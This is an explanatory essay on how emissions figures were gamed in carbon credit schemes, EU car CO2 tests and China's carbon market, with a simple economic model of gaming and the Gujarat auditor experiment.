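A study by the research institute RFF found that some factories received too many credits because they had increased production in the years the CDM used to set their baselines, while others received too few. Carbon Pulse reported that the two errors might have cancelled out.

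The Russian case was more extreme. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined factories that earned Joint Implementation credits by destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more potent gas. In 2011, three projects removed safeguards from their official documents and raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reported that at least two factories did not raise production of their main product to match, and that credits could bring in more than that product cost to make. SF6 waste reached up to 85 times the UN climate panel's default values.

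Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the finding. Schneider was an insider in the carbon credit system who sat on the CDM's Executive Board when the paper came out.

The EU banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market for emissions from 2013 onward. The CDM's board also tightened its methodology, but most factories never used the new version because demand had dried up and they had stopped issuing credits.

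Despite this history, Probst and colleagues estimate that 68% of HFC-23 credits represented real emission cuts, the highest share of any project type they assessed. The estimate rests on only a few factories, but the reasoning is sound. Hardly anyone would have destroyed the gas without being paid, so even if a factory doubled its waste gas, destroying the half it would have produced anyway was a real cut. The credits were still a very expensive way to get the gas destroyed. At under €1 a tonne, destroying the gas for all 540 million credits cost less than €540 million, while at €10 each the credits would have sold for €5.4 billion.

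### Would the wind farms have gone ahead anyway?

A larger share of wind farms' credits may have been worthless, although the farms did nothing as blatant as making extra waste. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) looked for wind farms in India that clearly had not needed the money from credits. Their 2021 working paper covered 1,350 farms, 472 of them in the CDM.

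The researchers could not observe what profit each investor had expected, so they compared farms that sold credits with farms that did not. If investors built a farm without credits on a site with weak wind, far from the nearest substation, then a credit-selling farm with stronger wind and a shorter connection would very likely have been built without credits too. At least 52% of the approved credits went to such farms. The true share could be higher, because the comparison can identify only obvious cases.

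LSE's announcement of the working paper applied the 52% to the whole CDM and suggested that the CDM might have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. That figure cannot refer only to credits issued so far, because the CDM and Joint Implementation together have issued 3.3 billion credits. It also assumes that the rate for Indian wind farms holds for factory and landfill projects.

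A study of 2,051 wind projects in China found no significant evidence that the 1,494 with CDM support were less profitable than the rest. Probst and colleagues therefore count none of the Chinese wind credits as real. This is harsh, since failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there was none. But wind farms are expensive to build and earn most of their income from selling electricity. Credit revenue was small by comparison and unpredictable, so banks would rarely have agreed to lend because of it.

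### How much forest did the credits save?

Many forest projects sell credits for preventing deforestation, under schemes known as REDD+. To set the baseline, the developer typically chooses a reference area and projects its past rate of clearing into the future. A developer that picks an area where people cleared forest quickly can claim to have saved more trees.

West and colleagues replaced these forecasts with observations in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023). For each project, they combined similar unprotected areas into a synthetic comparison, much as Bayer and Aklin did for countries, and measured how much forest people cleared there. They studied 26 sites in South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, and focused on 18 that had published enough about their baselines, according to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon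 cuts, study finds* (2023). Most projects did not significantly reduce deforestation, and the others saved much less than they claimed. Across this study and an earlier one of projects in Brazil, Probst and colleagues calculate that 8.2% of the credits represented real emissions cuts.

Some inflated baselines may have been honest errors, since clearing can slow for reasons no developer foresaw, such as a change of government. But the errors mostly favoured the sellers.

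Verra, whose rules most of these projects followed, called the study's conclusions "patently unreliable" in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). It noted that it had 93 registered projects of this kind, so the sample left out most of them. But 26 is more than a quarter of 93, which is enough to reveal a common fault. The developer Permian Global, in *Response to West et al. (2023)*, questioned how the researchers chose their comparison areas and pointed out that they had studied only one kind of forest project.

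A more serious objection is that the satellite maps can miss a lot of clearing in Africa's drier forests. If a map misses most of the clearing both inside and outside a project, the difference between the two will look too small, and a successful project may appear to have done nothing.

The estimated share of real credits depends on the method and on which projects are studied. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues studied 40 projects and put the share at 42%. Much of the difference from West's estimate came from studying different projects. On the 26 projects that both teams covered, Guizar-Coutiño's team found that 18.5% of credits were real and West's team found 10.5%. Their scores for individual projects agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.4, so one study is not enough to condemn any single project. Both teams found that these projects as a group had sold several times more credits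 than they had earned.

In the United States, landowners can earn credits for storing more carbon in forests they already manage. California's rules often set the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. Suppose the average is 100 tonnes per hectare and an owner's land already holds 130. The owner can claim credits for the extra 30 tonnes per hectare without changing anything. Owners choose whether to join, and those with the most to gain sign up. A study of 90 such projects found that their land had been logged less than average for decades before the projects began.

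Even with a good baseline, projects can receive too many credits. Developers of 12 tropical forest projects estimated 23% to 30% more carbon per hectare than the scientific literature supports. Forests can also burn down after a developer has sold the credits, so projects put some credits into a shared reserve as insurance. A study of 57 forestry projects found that they had set aside too few credits and had received 26.5% more to sell than a prudent risk assessment would have allowed.

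### Which credits held up better?

Probst and colleagues began with nearly 65,000 search results and kept only studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the project. That left 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. These projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimate that 812 million of these credits did not represent real cuts.

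| Project type | Share of credits judged real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Factories made extra waste gas |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines predicted too much clearing |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Factories made extra waste gas |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated fuel savings |
| Wind power in China | None detected | Farms would probably have gone ahead anyway |
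| Forest management in the United States | None detected | Owners of well-stocked forests signed up |

The synthesis relies partly on studies by its own authors, including Schneider on waste gases, West on deforestation, and Gill-Wiehl and Haya on cookstoves. That is common in a small field, but it means the synthesis is not an independent check on their work. The synthesis also describes 812 million as a lower bound. This is right for the number of worthless credits, since other projects can only add to it, but it doesn't show that unstudied projects did just as badly.

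The cookstove projects show how much depends on measurement. Developers give households stoves that need less firewood, then usually rely on surveys to find out whether people use them. Respondents may give the answer they think the developer wants. In one randomised trial in India, 40% of the households given a new stove kept using the old one as well, and the researchers found no significant fall in firewood use. A Gold Standard methodology based on metering the stoves or their fuel directly had the lowest risk of excess credits of the five methodologies that researchers compared.

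Nitric acid factories, which release the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide, also have a better record. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examined that programme's six largest project types and found that only nitric acid projects were of high quality overall. The CDM's older rules for these factories left more room for excess credits, but under its newer rules they probably receive fewer credits than they earn. HFC-23 projects had similar advantages, since factories could measure the gas and had no other reason to destroy it. Their weakness was that factories could also decide how much of the gas to make.

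### Did credits give buyers an excuse to emit?

When a buyer uses credits in place of its own cuts, even perfect credits only keep total emissions the same. If a buyer buys 100 credits instead of cutting its own emissions by 100 tonnes, and 16 of those credits are real, total emissions are 84 tonnes higher than if it had made the cuts.

Buyers with legal limits do use credits in this way. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits did not represent additional cuts. They conclude that the programme may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home. The harm in Europe may turn out smaller than such totals imply, because credits added to the surplus of allowances in the EU ETS, and the EU has since cancelled many of those allowances.

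Whether a worthless credit raises emissions in a voluntary market depends on what the buyer would have done without it. If an airline drops a plan to buy more efficient aircraft because credits are cheaper, it emits more than it would have. An airline that never intended to fly less wastes its money and misleads its passengers, but the credit doesn't raise its emissions. It is hard to tell how often credits replace real cuts by comparing companies that buy them with companies that don't, because the buyers may have cared more about the climate to begin with.

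Malte Toetzke, who co-wrote the synthesis, argued in his university's announcement (TUM, 2024) that limiting credits to projects that really need them would make credits more expensive and give companies more reason to cut their own emissions. But lost trust could also hurt good projects. Two scientists based in Britain told Mongabay that companies might stop paying for forest conservation if they feared accusations of greenwashing.

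### What have the reforms changed?

Some programmes have stopped accepting the weakest types of project. Verra and the Gold Standard now exclude wind farms in most countries, although a newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, has accepted them. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a private body, awards a quality label to methodologies that meet its standards, and in 2024 it refused the label to existing renewable energy methodologies. Such screening is promising because it removes whole categories of doubtful projects without anyone having to guess what each investor would have done without the credits.

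Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which governs trade in credits between countries, now requires lower baselines for projects under its UN-run mechanism, as well as stricter accounting. When a country authorises the sale of a credit abroad, it must add the tonne that credit represents back to its own reported emissions, so that two countries do not both count the same cut. In principle, this also gives governments a reason to block worthless credits, since each one sold abroad makes their own target harder to meet.

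Joint Implementation had a similar safeguard, which did not work. A country that issued a credit had to give up one of its own emission units under the Kyoto Protocol. But Russia and Ukraine had far more units than they needed because their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, so they lost little by giving some up. A country with an easy target under the Paris Agreement would have equally little reason to be strict about the credits it issues. According to a VoxDev column, Article 6 and new schemes in China and India allow trading under rules similar to the CDM's and risk repeating its problems.

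The EU stopped accepting international credits in its carbon market after 2020, but it is preparing to buy them again. In March 2026 it adopted a target of cutting net emissions to 90% below 1990 levels by 2040. Domestic cuts must provide 85 percentage points, and international credits can provide up to 5, according to the European Commission's *2040 climate target*. The Commission's July proposal for the carbon market would let the EU buy up to 260 million credits between 2036 and 2040 to ease the pressure on industries such as steel and cement, according to Renewable Matter.

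The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) explains that under this plan a central facility would consider buying the credits. A public buyer has more reason to care about quality than a company that only needs to meet its limit. But if the EU bought all 260 million credits and only 16% were real, about 220 million tonnes of the promised cuts would not exist. New credits should do better because their rules are stricter, but nobody yet knows by how much.

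Under the proposal, the cap would fall by 1.7% a year from 2036 on the assumption that good credits are available, and by 2.7% if they are not, according to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026). European industry's emissions limit would therefore depend on whether the credits were judged good enough, so companies that want a looser cap would have a reason to argue that they are. Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes an adviser at the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, who wants to keep credits as a "strategic last resort reserve". Governments and Parliament were still negotiating over the credits in November, and the Clean Air Task Force, in *International Credits and Post-2030 National Climate Targets*, expected the Commission to propose detailed purchasing rules by early 2027.

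## How much of the fall in new cars' official CO2 figures was real?

About a third of it was real, at least until 2017, which is still a larger share than for most carbon credits. Between 2001 and 2017, the average new EU car's CO2 emissions in official laboratory tests fell by 51 grams per kilometre (g/km), from 170 to 119. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) estimates from German drivers' fuel records that emissions on the road fell by only 19 g/km, from 182 to 163. *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) attributes the growing gap between test and road emissions to gaming by carmakers.

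### How does a car get its official figure?

In 2009 the EU passed its first binding limit on new cars' CO2. Each company's new cars had to average no more than 130 g/km, with a looser limit for makers of heavy cars, and the rule applied in full from 2015. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that carmakers would have owed an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their cars unchanged. Several governments also began to tax cars by their official CO2 figures.

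Until 2017 those figures came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) test. Testers first let the car coast to measure how much the air and the tyres slowed it down. Then, in a laboratory, they put it on rollers that imitated this resistance, and a professional driver took it through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations while instruments measured the exhaust.

Carmakers paid the companies that ran the tests, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to modify the test car. They could remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. They could also tune the engine to the test's predictable speeds. All this lowered the official figure, but the cars that customers bought burned as much fuel as before. (The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 concerned nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant.)

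The coasting test was especially useful to carmakers because a low resistance figure made the laboratory rollers easier to turn. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that unrealistically low resistance figures explained more than a third of the gap between laboratory and road emissions, and another that loose laboratory rules explained more than half. Some of the gap had more innocent causes. For example, air conditioning became almost universal but stayed off during the laboratory test.

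### How much of the improvement was gaming?

Tietge and colleagues combined 15 sets of fuel records, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, from sources such as company fuel cards, magazine road tests and websites where drivers log their fuel. New cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more by 2017. Drivers who log their fuel may be atypical, but that could explain the growing gap only if they became less typical every year. The gap also tended to jump when carmakers redesigned a model, which suggests that it grew because of the test rather than the drivers.

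Reynaert and Sallee used fuel-card records from 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars, between 2004 and 2015. Drivers entered their mileage whenever they bought fuel, so the researchers could calculate fuel consumption by dividing the litres bought by the distance since the last fill-up. They compared cars released in different years, controlling for the model, the distance each driver covered and the date of the fill-up. They could separate the effect of release year from that of driving conditions because cars from different release years were in use at the same time. For example, cars released in 2008 and 2009 were both in use in 2010.

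Before the EU announced its limit in 2007, the gap in the Dutch data was between 10% and 15%. For cars released in 2014 it was above 45%, and it had grown for every major brand. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since 2007 was false. Because the limit affected all carmakers at once, Reynaert and Sallee had no unregulated group to compare them with. They call their evidence of gaming suggestive but could not think of a plausible alternative explanation.

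Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, looked at how carmakers lowered their official figures. They could have sold smaller cars, but the data for 1998 to 2011 show that they relied on new technology and gaming instead. To separate these two, Reynaert estimated an equation that, without its error term, is:

log(*eᵢₜ*) = *ζₜ* + *η* log(*xᵢₜ*)

Here *eᵢₜ* is the emissions of car *i* in year *t*, and *xᵢₜ* is its weight, power and size. The term *ζₜ* falls when cars of the same weight, power and size emit less than they did the year before. This yearly improvement rose by about 2.4 percentage points after 2007 when measured with official emissions, but by only about 0.7 when measured with emissions on the road. So roughly 30% of the extra improvement was real and 70% was gaming.

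Reynaert then simulated the car market with and without the limit, allowing for a 6% improvement that would probably have happened anyway. In the simulation, the limit cut new cars' actual emissions by about 5%, against a target of 18%. The cut would have been nearly 13% if carmakers had been unable to game the test. The simulation takes gaming's 70% share as given, so any error in that share also affects the 5% estimate.

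The two studies are not independent, because Reynaert used the road data that Reynaert and Sallee constructed. The German fuel records are a better check, and according to them about 63% of the official fall between 2001 and 2017 did not occur on the road. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, found that the fuel-card data represent Dutch cars well when it compared them with official meter readings.

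Despite this gaming, on-road emissions fell faster after the 2007 announcement. By Tietge and colleagues' figures, they fell by about 2 g/km in the six years before it and 17 g/km in the ten years after. New national taxes may explain part of the change, but Reynaert also found a real cut in a simulation that isolates the effect of the EU limit.

Reynaert estimates that the CO2 limit cost buyers and carmakers about €3.2 billion for each year's car sales, or €265 per tonne of CO2 avoided. The benefits exceeded this cost only after counting reductions in traffic and local pollution, and the fuel savings that buyers had undervalued when choosing a car.

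### Who gained and who lost?

Gaming gave buyers false information, and Tietge and colleagues put the unexpected fuel cost at about €400 a year for the average new car. But it also saved carmakers money, some of which reached buyers as lower prices. A carmaker that complied honestly would have had to fit more expensive technology or raise the prices of its models that burned more fuel.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated both effects in the Dutch market under a rule requiring a 5% improvement. If carmakers met it entirely by gaming and buyers believed the false figures, the average household lost €17 through poor choices but gained €232 from lower prices, leaving it €215 better off than if carmakers had complied honestly. Without a rule to avoid, the same gaming cost the average household €24, partly because carmakers could charge more for cars that seemed economical.

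Reynaert and Sallee calculated the €215 gain by assuming that honest carmakers would have complied by changing their prices, but Reynaert found that real carmakers hardly did this. When they assumed better technology instead, the gain shrank to €73 or €126, depending on what the technology cost. If the technology paid for itself in fuel savings, gaming left households €375 worse off. These figures also leave out climate damage, which gaming increased in every case.

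Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that governments in 11 countries lost about €10 billion in tax revenue in 2016. In the simulation, a carmaker that stayed honest while all its rivals gamed the test lost 16% of its profit, which helps explain why the whole industry gamed it.

### A better test with a new weakness

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to real driving. The European Commission says national authorities must now also test cars already in use to check their official values. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the new test narrowed the gap to about 8% for cars registered in 2018.

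But the changeover gave carmakers a temporary reason to report high emissions in the new test. Regulators still used the old test to check whether carmakers met the 2020 and 2021 limits, and would use results from the new test as the baseline for later targets. Suppose a carmaker's cars really emit 100 g/km in the new test and it must cut that by 15%, to 85. If it reports 105 instead, its target becomes about 89, and it has to cut only 11 g/km rather than 15. Developers of forest projects gain from inflated baselines in much the same way.

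Transport & Environment (T&E), a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that raising the new test's results by 10 g/km would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. Its later *Cars climate brief #1* put the manipulation at about 5%, and cited estimates from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that the new figures should have been 5% lower.

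The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions widened from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. This is consistent with carmakers having inflated their early figures and then let them fall, but it is only indirect evidence, because ordinary gaming of the new test could have produced the same pattern.

### Fuel meters in eight million cars

Since 2021, every new car in the EU with a combustion engine, including hybrids, has had to carry a meter that records its fuel use and distance travelled. Garages read the meters during repairs and, since 2023, inspectors read them at routine inspections, if the owner agrees. Carmakers and governments send the readings to the Commission, which uses them to check whether test results still represent real driving, according to the European Environment Agency.

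Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. Among cars without a plug, real emissions exceeded the official figure by 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. The 2023 estimate is less certain because the readings covered only 13% of eligible new cars from that year, compared with 42% from 2021.

An earlier study, ICCT (2024), had found that combustion cars and ordinary hybrids improved much less on the road than in tests. (The ICCT is the research organisation behind all these comparisons of laboratory and road.) Including battery-electric cars changes the picture considerably:

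| New cars in the EU | Official change | Estimated real change |
|---|---|---|
| All cars, 2001–2017 (Tietge and colleagues) | −30% | −10% |
| Combustion cars and hybrids, 2009–2022 (ICCT) | −19.5% | −5.8% |
| All cars, 2018–2023 (Díaz and colleagues) | −28% | −15% |
| The same, without zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

Almost all the real progress between 2018 and 2023 came from battery-electric cars. They have no tailpipe emissions in the laboratory or on the road, so selling more of them lowered both a carmaker's official average and its real one. The EU limit rewarded those sales, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of subsidies or falling battery prices.

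### How can a plug-in hybrid emit six times its official figure?

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that the driver can charge from the mains. Its emissions depend on how often the driver charges it, which no laboratory test can measure. Regulators therefore assume that a certain share of its driving is electric. This share, called the utility factor, is higher for cars with a longer electric range.

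For recent cars, the assumed share of distance driven on the battery averaged about 84%, while the meters recorded about 27%, according to T&E's report *Smoke screen* (2025). Suppose a car emits 175 g/km when its engine is running and nothing when it runs on the battery. At the assumed share, the car uses its engine for 16% of the distance, so its official figure is 0.16 × 175 = 28 g/km. At the measured share, it uses its engine for 73% of the distance and emits 0.73 × 175 = 128 g/km.

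The real averages were close to this. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 officially averaged 28 g/km but emitted 138, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (2026), which reports T&E's analysis of the meter data. The extra 10 g/km may arise because the engine often starts even in electric mode. For cars registered in 2024, the official average fell to 24 g/km while real emissions rose to 145.

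Plug-in hybrids' false figures also let a company sell more high-emitting cars. If its cars must average no more than 94 g/km, selling one plug-in hybrid with an official figure of 28 allows it to sell one combustion car at 160. On the road, the hybrid would emit 138 g/km and the combustion car 19% more than its official figure, so the pair would average about 164 g/km. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports an ICCT estimate that each year's new plug-in hybrids will emit about 20 million tonnes more CO2 over their lifetimes than their official figures imply.

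Plug-in hybrids use 5.9 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres on average, compared with about 7 for combustion cars, according to Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*. The official figure is therefore right that they use less fuel, but it greatly exaggerates the benefit. The exaggeration began with a regulator's bad assumption, and carmakers could profit from it without tampering with tests.

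Drivers' habits can also change. Grigolon, Park and Remmy (2025) studied fuel records from a German website and found that owners of plug-in hybrids charged them more when fuel prices rose. These owners drove on electricity about half as far as the official figures suggested, a higher share than the 27% in the meter data.

### What are the rules in 2026?

The EU plans to assume from 2027 that plug-in hybrids do a smaller share of their driving on electricity, which would raise their official CO2 figures. Öko-Institut (2025) noted proposals to suspend the coming adjustments, and The Next Web reported that carmakers were pressing governments in September 2026 to cancel the 2027 one. The Commission has also proposed weakening the requirement that all new cars have zero tailpipe emissions from 2035.

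For cars in general, the law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether, from 2030, it could adjust each carmaker's results to reflect real emissions. Díaz and colleagues support a mechanism that would proportionally lower the CO2 target of any carmaker whose gap had grown, and they think the meter data would allow this as early as 2027. The mechanism would stop the gap from growing, but carmakers could keep the advantage they already have.

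New car models approved from 29 November 2026 must send their meter readings to the manufacturer wirelessly, which will provide more data. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, points out that regulators could use such readings instead of test results. A plug-in hybrid's official figure would then depend on how much fuel its owners burned, and carmakers would have a reason to sell it to people who charge it.

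## Why did some gamed metrics keep working while others failed?

Companies gamed the official numbers for carbon credits and cars far more than those in the EU ETS, and the gaming did different kinds of damage. The harm depends on how much gaming costs compared with real emissions cuts, and on how the rule uses the reported number. A small model illustrates the effect of these two factors.

### A model with one firm

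Suppose a firm reports an emissions cut of *a* + *g* tonnes, where *a* is abatement and *g* is gaming. Abatement costs *αa*²/2 and gaming costs *βg*²/2, so each extra tonne of either costs more than the last. The next tonne costs about *αa* for abatement and *βg* for gaming.

Let *α* be 2, so that the firm can cut 30 real tonnes before the next one costs €60. If *β* is 6, gaming is harder than abatement, and the firm can invent only 10 tonnes before reaching that cost. If *β* is 0.5, it can invent 120.

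If the government pays a price *p* for each reported tonne, the firm keeps abating and gaming until one more tonne of either would cost *p*. It therefore chooses *a* = *p*/*α* and *g* = *p*/*β*. At €60, the firm cuts 30 real tonnes however easy gaming is, but the government also wastes money on false tonnes. When *β* is 0.5, the government spends €9,000 on 30 real tonnes, or €300 each.

If the government instead requires a reported cut of *T*, the firm chooses the cheapest mix of abatement and gaming that adds up to *T*. At that mix, the next tonne of either costs the same, so *αa* = *βg* and *a* = *βT*/(*α* + *β*). Each false tonne replaces a real one. With a target of 40 tonnes, an honest firm would cut 40, while a firm that games the number cuts 30 if *β* is 6 and only 8 if *β* is 0.5.

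Suppose the firm sells its reported tonnes as credits at €60. It chooses the same *a* and *g* as when the government paid, but the buyers use the credits to emit *a* + *g* tonnes that they would otherwise have avoided. Total emissions therefore rise by (*a* + *g*) − *a* = *g*.

| Rule | *β* | Reported cut | Real cut | Gaming | Change in total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of €60 | 6 | 40 | 30 | 10 | −30 |
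| Price of €60 | 0.5 | 150 | 30 | 120 | −30 |
| Target of 40 | 6 | 40 | 30 | 10 | −30 |
| Target of 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | 32 | −8 |
| Credits at €60 | 6 | 40 | 30 | 10 | +10 |
| Credits at €60 | 0.5 | 150 | 30 | 120 | +120 |

The EU's limit on new cars' CO2 worked like the target. For a single plant, a carbon market works like a government payment, because the plant saves the price of an allowance for each tonne it cuts or hides. But the market as a whole works like the target. The plants' total reported emissions must fit under the cap, so false cuts replace real ones. False cuts also lower the price of an allowance. If every plant were like the firm in the model and had to report an average cut of 40 tonnes, an allowance would cost €60 with *β* at 6 and €16 with *β* at 0.5. A low carbon price can therefore result from cheap gaming, as well as from cheap abatement or too many allowances.

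The model simplifies ideas from two papers on pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. In their model, workers may also improve some measures through unwanted activities, such as manipulating accounts. The case for rewarding any one task weakens as the other tasks competing for a worker's attention become harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

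Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that rewards based on something other than the employer's real goal generally fall short of ideal incentives. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the goal.

The carbon model gives a similar result. If a tonne of real abatement is worth €60 to society and everything the firm spends on gaming is wasted, the best price is 60*β*/(*α* + *β*), which is €45 when *β* is 6 and €12 when *β* is 0.5. A higher price would bring more abatement, but the extra waste would outweigh it.

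### What changes without the assumptions?

In the model, gaming doesn't make abatement harder, but in a real firm it could, because the same engineers may do both. Suppose each gamed tonne adds €0.40 to the cost of the next real one. With a price of €60 and *β* at 0.5, the firm would cut about 7 real tonnes instead of 30, while still falsely reporting about 114 more. So even under a fixed price, cheap gaming can crowd out real cuts.

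Gaming may not get steadily harder as a firm does more of it, either. Once a laboratory has forged one test report, forging another is easy, so a firm may game a great deal or not at all.

The model also assumes the rule caused every cut counted in *a*. Credits for a wind farm that would have been built anyway work like gamed tonnes that cost almost nothing to produce. On the other hand, the credit result assumes buyers would otherwise have made the cuts themselves. If they wouldn't have, total emissions fall by *a*, however many credits are false.

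### Which conditions made a difference?

Five conditions might explain why the EU ETS held up better than credits or the car test.

| Condition | EU ETS | Carbon credits | Car tests until 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the quantity measured or inferred? | Mostly measured, from fuel burned | Always partly inferred, because of the baseline | Measured, but in a laboratory |
| Was gaming cheap compared with real cuts? | Probably not | Often almost free | Yes |
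| Who paid the verifier? | The plant | The project developer | The carmaker |
| Could independent data expose errors? | Yes, from fuel records | Sometimes, for instance from satellites | Yes, from drivers' fuel records |
| Could regulators tighten the rule? | Yes, but slowly | Mainly for new credits | Yes, but slowly |

Three schemes are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, so the more useful evidence comes from comparisons within a scheme.

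Evidence from the car rules strongly supports measuring quantities where possible instead of inferring them. Official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids rest on an assumed share of electric driving, and these cars exceeded their figures on the road by far more than ordinary cars did. The comparison is a good one because the same companies made both kinds of car under the same regulators.

Measurement is not enough by itself, however. Factories could measure the SF6 they destroyed, but they could also make more of it.

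Taping over a car's seams and over-inflating its tyres costs very little compared with developing a better engine. This evidence that gaming was cheap doesn't depend on how much of it companies did, so the argument isn't circular. Reynaert found that about 30% of the extra improvement in official figures was real, which implies a *β* of about 0.43 times *α* in the model. The EU's stricter 2017 test narrowed the gap between official and road emissions, as a higher *β* would, although it also resembled normal driving more closely.

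To hide emissions, a plant in the EU ETS would usually have had to understate the fuel it burned, which its suppliers' invoices could contradict. That probably made gaming hard, but nobody has measured how hard. Most of the scheme's early flaws came from governments issuing too many allowances rather than from plants hiding emissions. In the model, that means a low target (*T*) rather than a low *β*, and a low target produces small but mostly real cuts.

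### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Plants, project developers and carmakers all paid the companies that checked their figures, so that arrangement can't explain why the EU ETS did better than the other two. It could still have made all three worse.

The best evidence comes from ordinary air and water pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing rules, each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

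The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

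Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, only 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of repeat measurements. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

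The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

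The result for pollution is less certain than the result for honesty because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

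The experiment also does not show which of the changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The results are strong evidence for the whole package, but not for central payment alone. They also do not show whether auditors would stay honest, since they might eventually collude with the people who recheck their work.

### Fake coal samples in China's carbon market

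China's national carbon market began trading in July 2021. It covers power companies that emit about 5.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than any other carbon market covers, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *Progress Report of China's National Carbon Market (2024)* (2024). A coal plant's emissions depend on how much coal it burns and how much carbon the coal contains. Measuring the carbon content requires testing samples, which a plant can choose or fake.

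The first scandal broke in July, the month trading began, when reports exposed a consultancy, Zhongtan Nengtou, that had falsified data for companies in the market, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* reports that from October to December the ministry sent out 31 inspection teams, which tested coal and checked records. In March 2022 the ministry published its findings on Zhongtan Nengtou and three other firms.

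According to S&P Global (2022), the ministry found that Zhongtan Nengtou had forged coal test reports and advised power companies to prepare fake samples to replace the monthly ones they had thrown away. Zhongtan Nengtou's contract with clients promised to turn their losses on allowances into profits. A testing institute, Liaoning Dongmei, put false dates on its reports of coal's carbon content.

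The other two firms were supposed to catch such tricks. SinoCarbon overlooked fraudulent tests and statistical errors, and the employees who signed its verification reports had not done the work, as China Daily also reported. At Qingdao Xinuo, verifiers mostly walked around the plants and took photographs. SinoCarbon admitted errors but blamed COVID-19 quarantine rules and said companies had deceived it with false documents.

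In China, local governments are responsible for verifying emissions reports, with help from technical firms. Verifiers can therefore be careless even when the polluter doesn't control the verification. The Gujarat auditors knew that somebody might repeat their measurements, but before the inspections, China's verifiers had much less reason to expect this.
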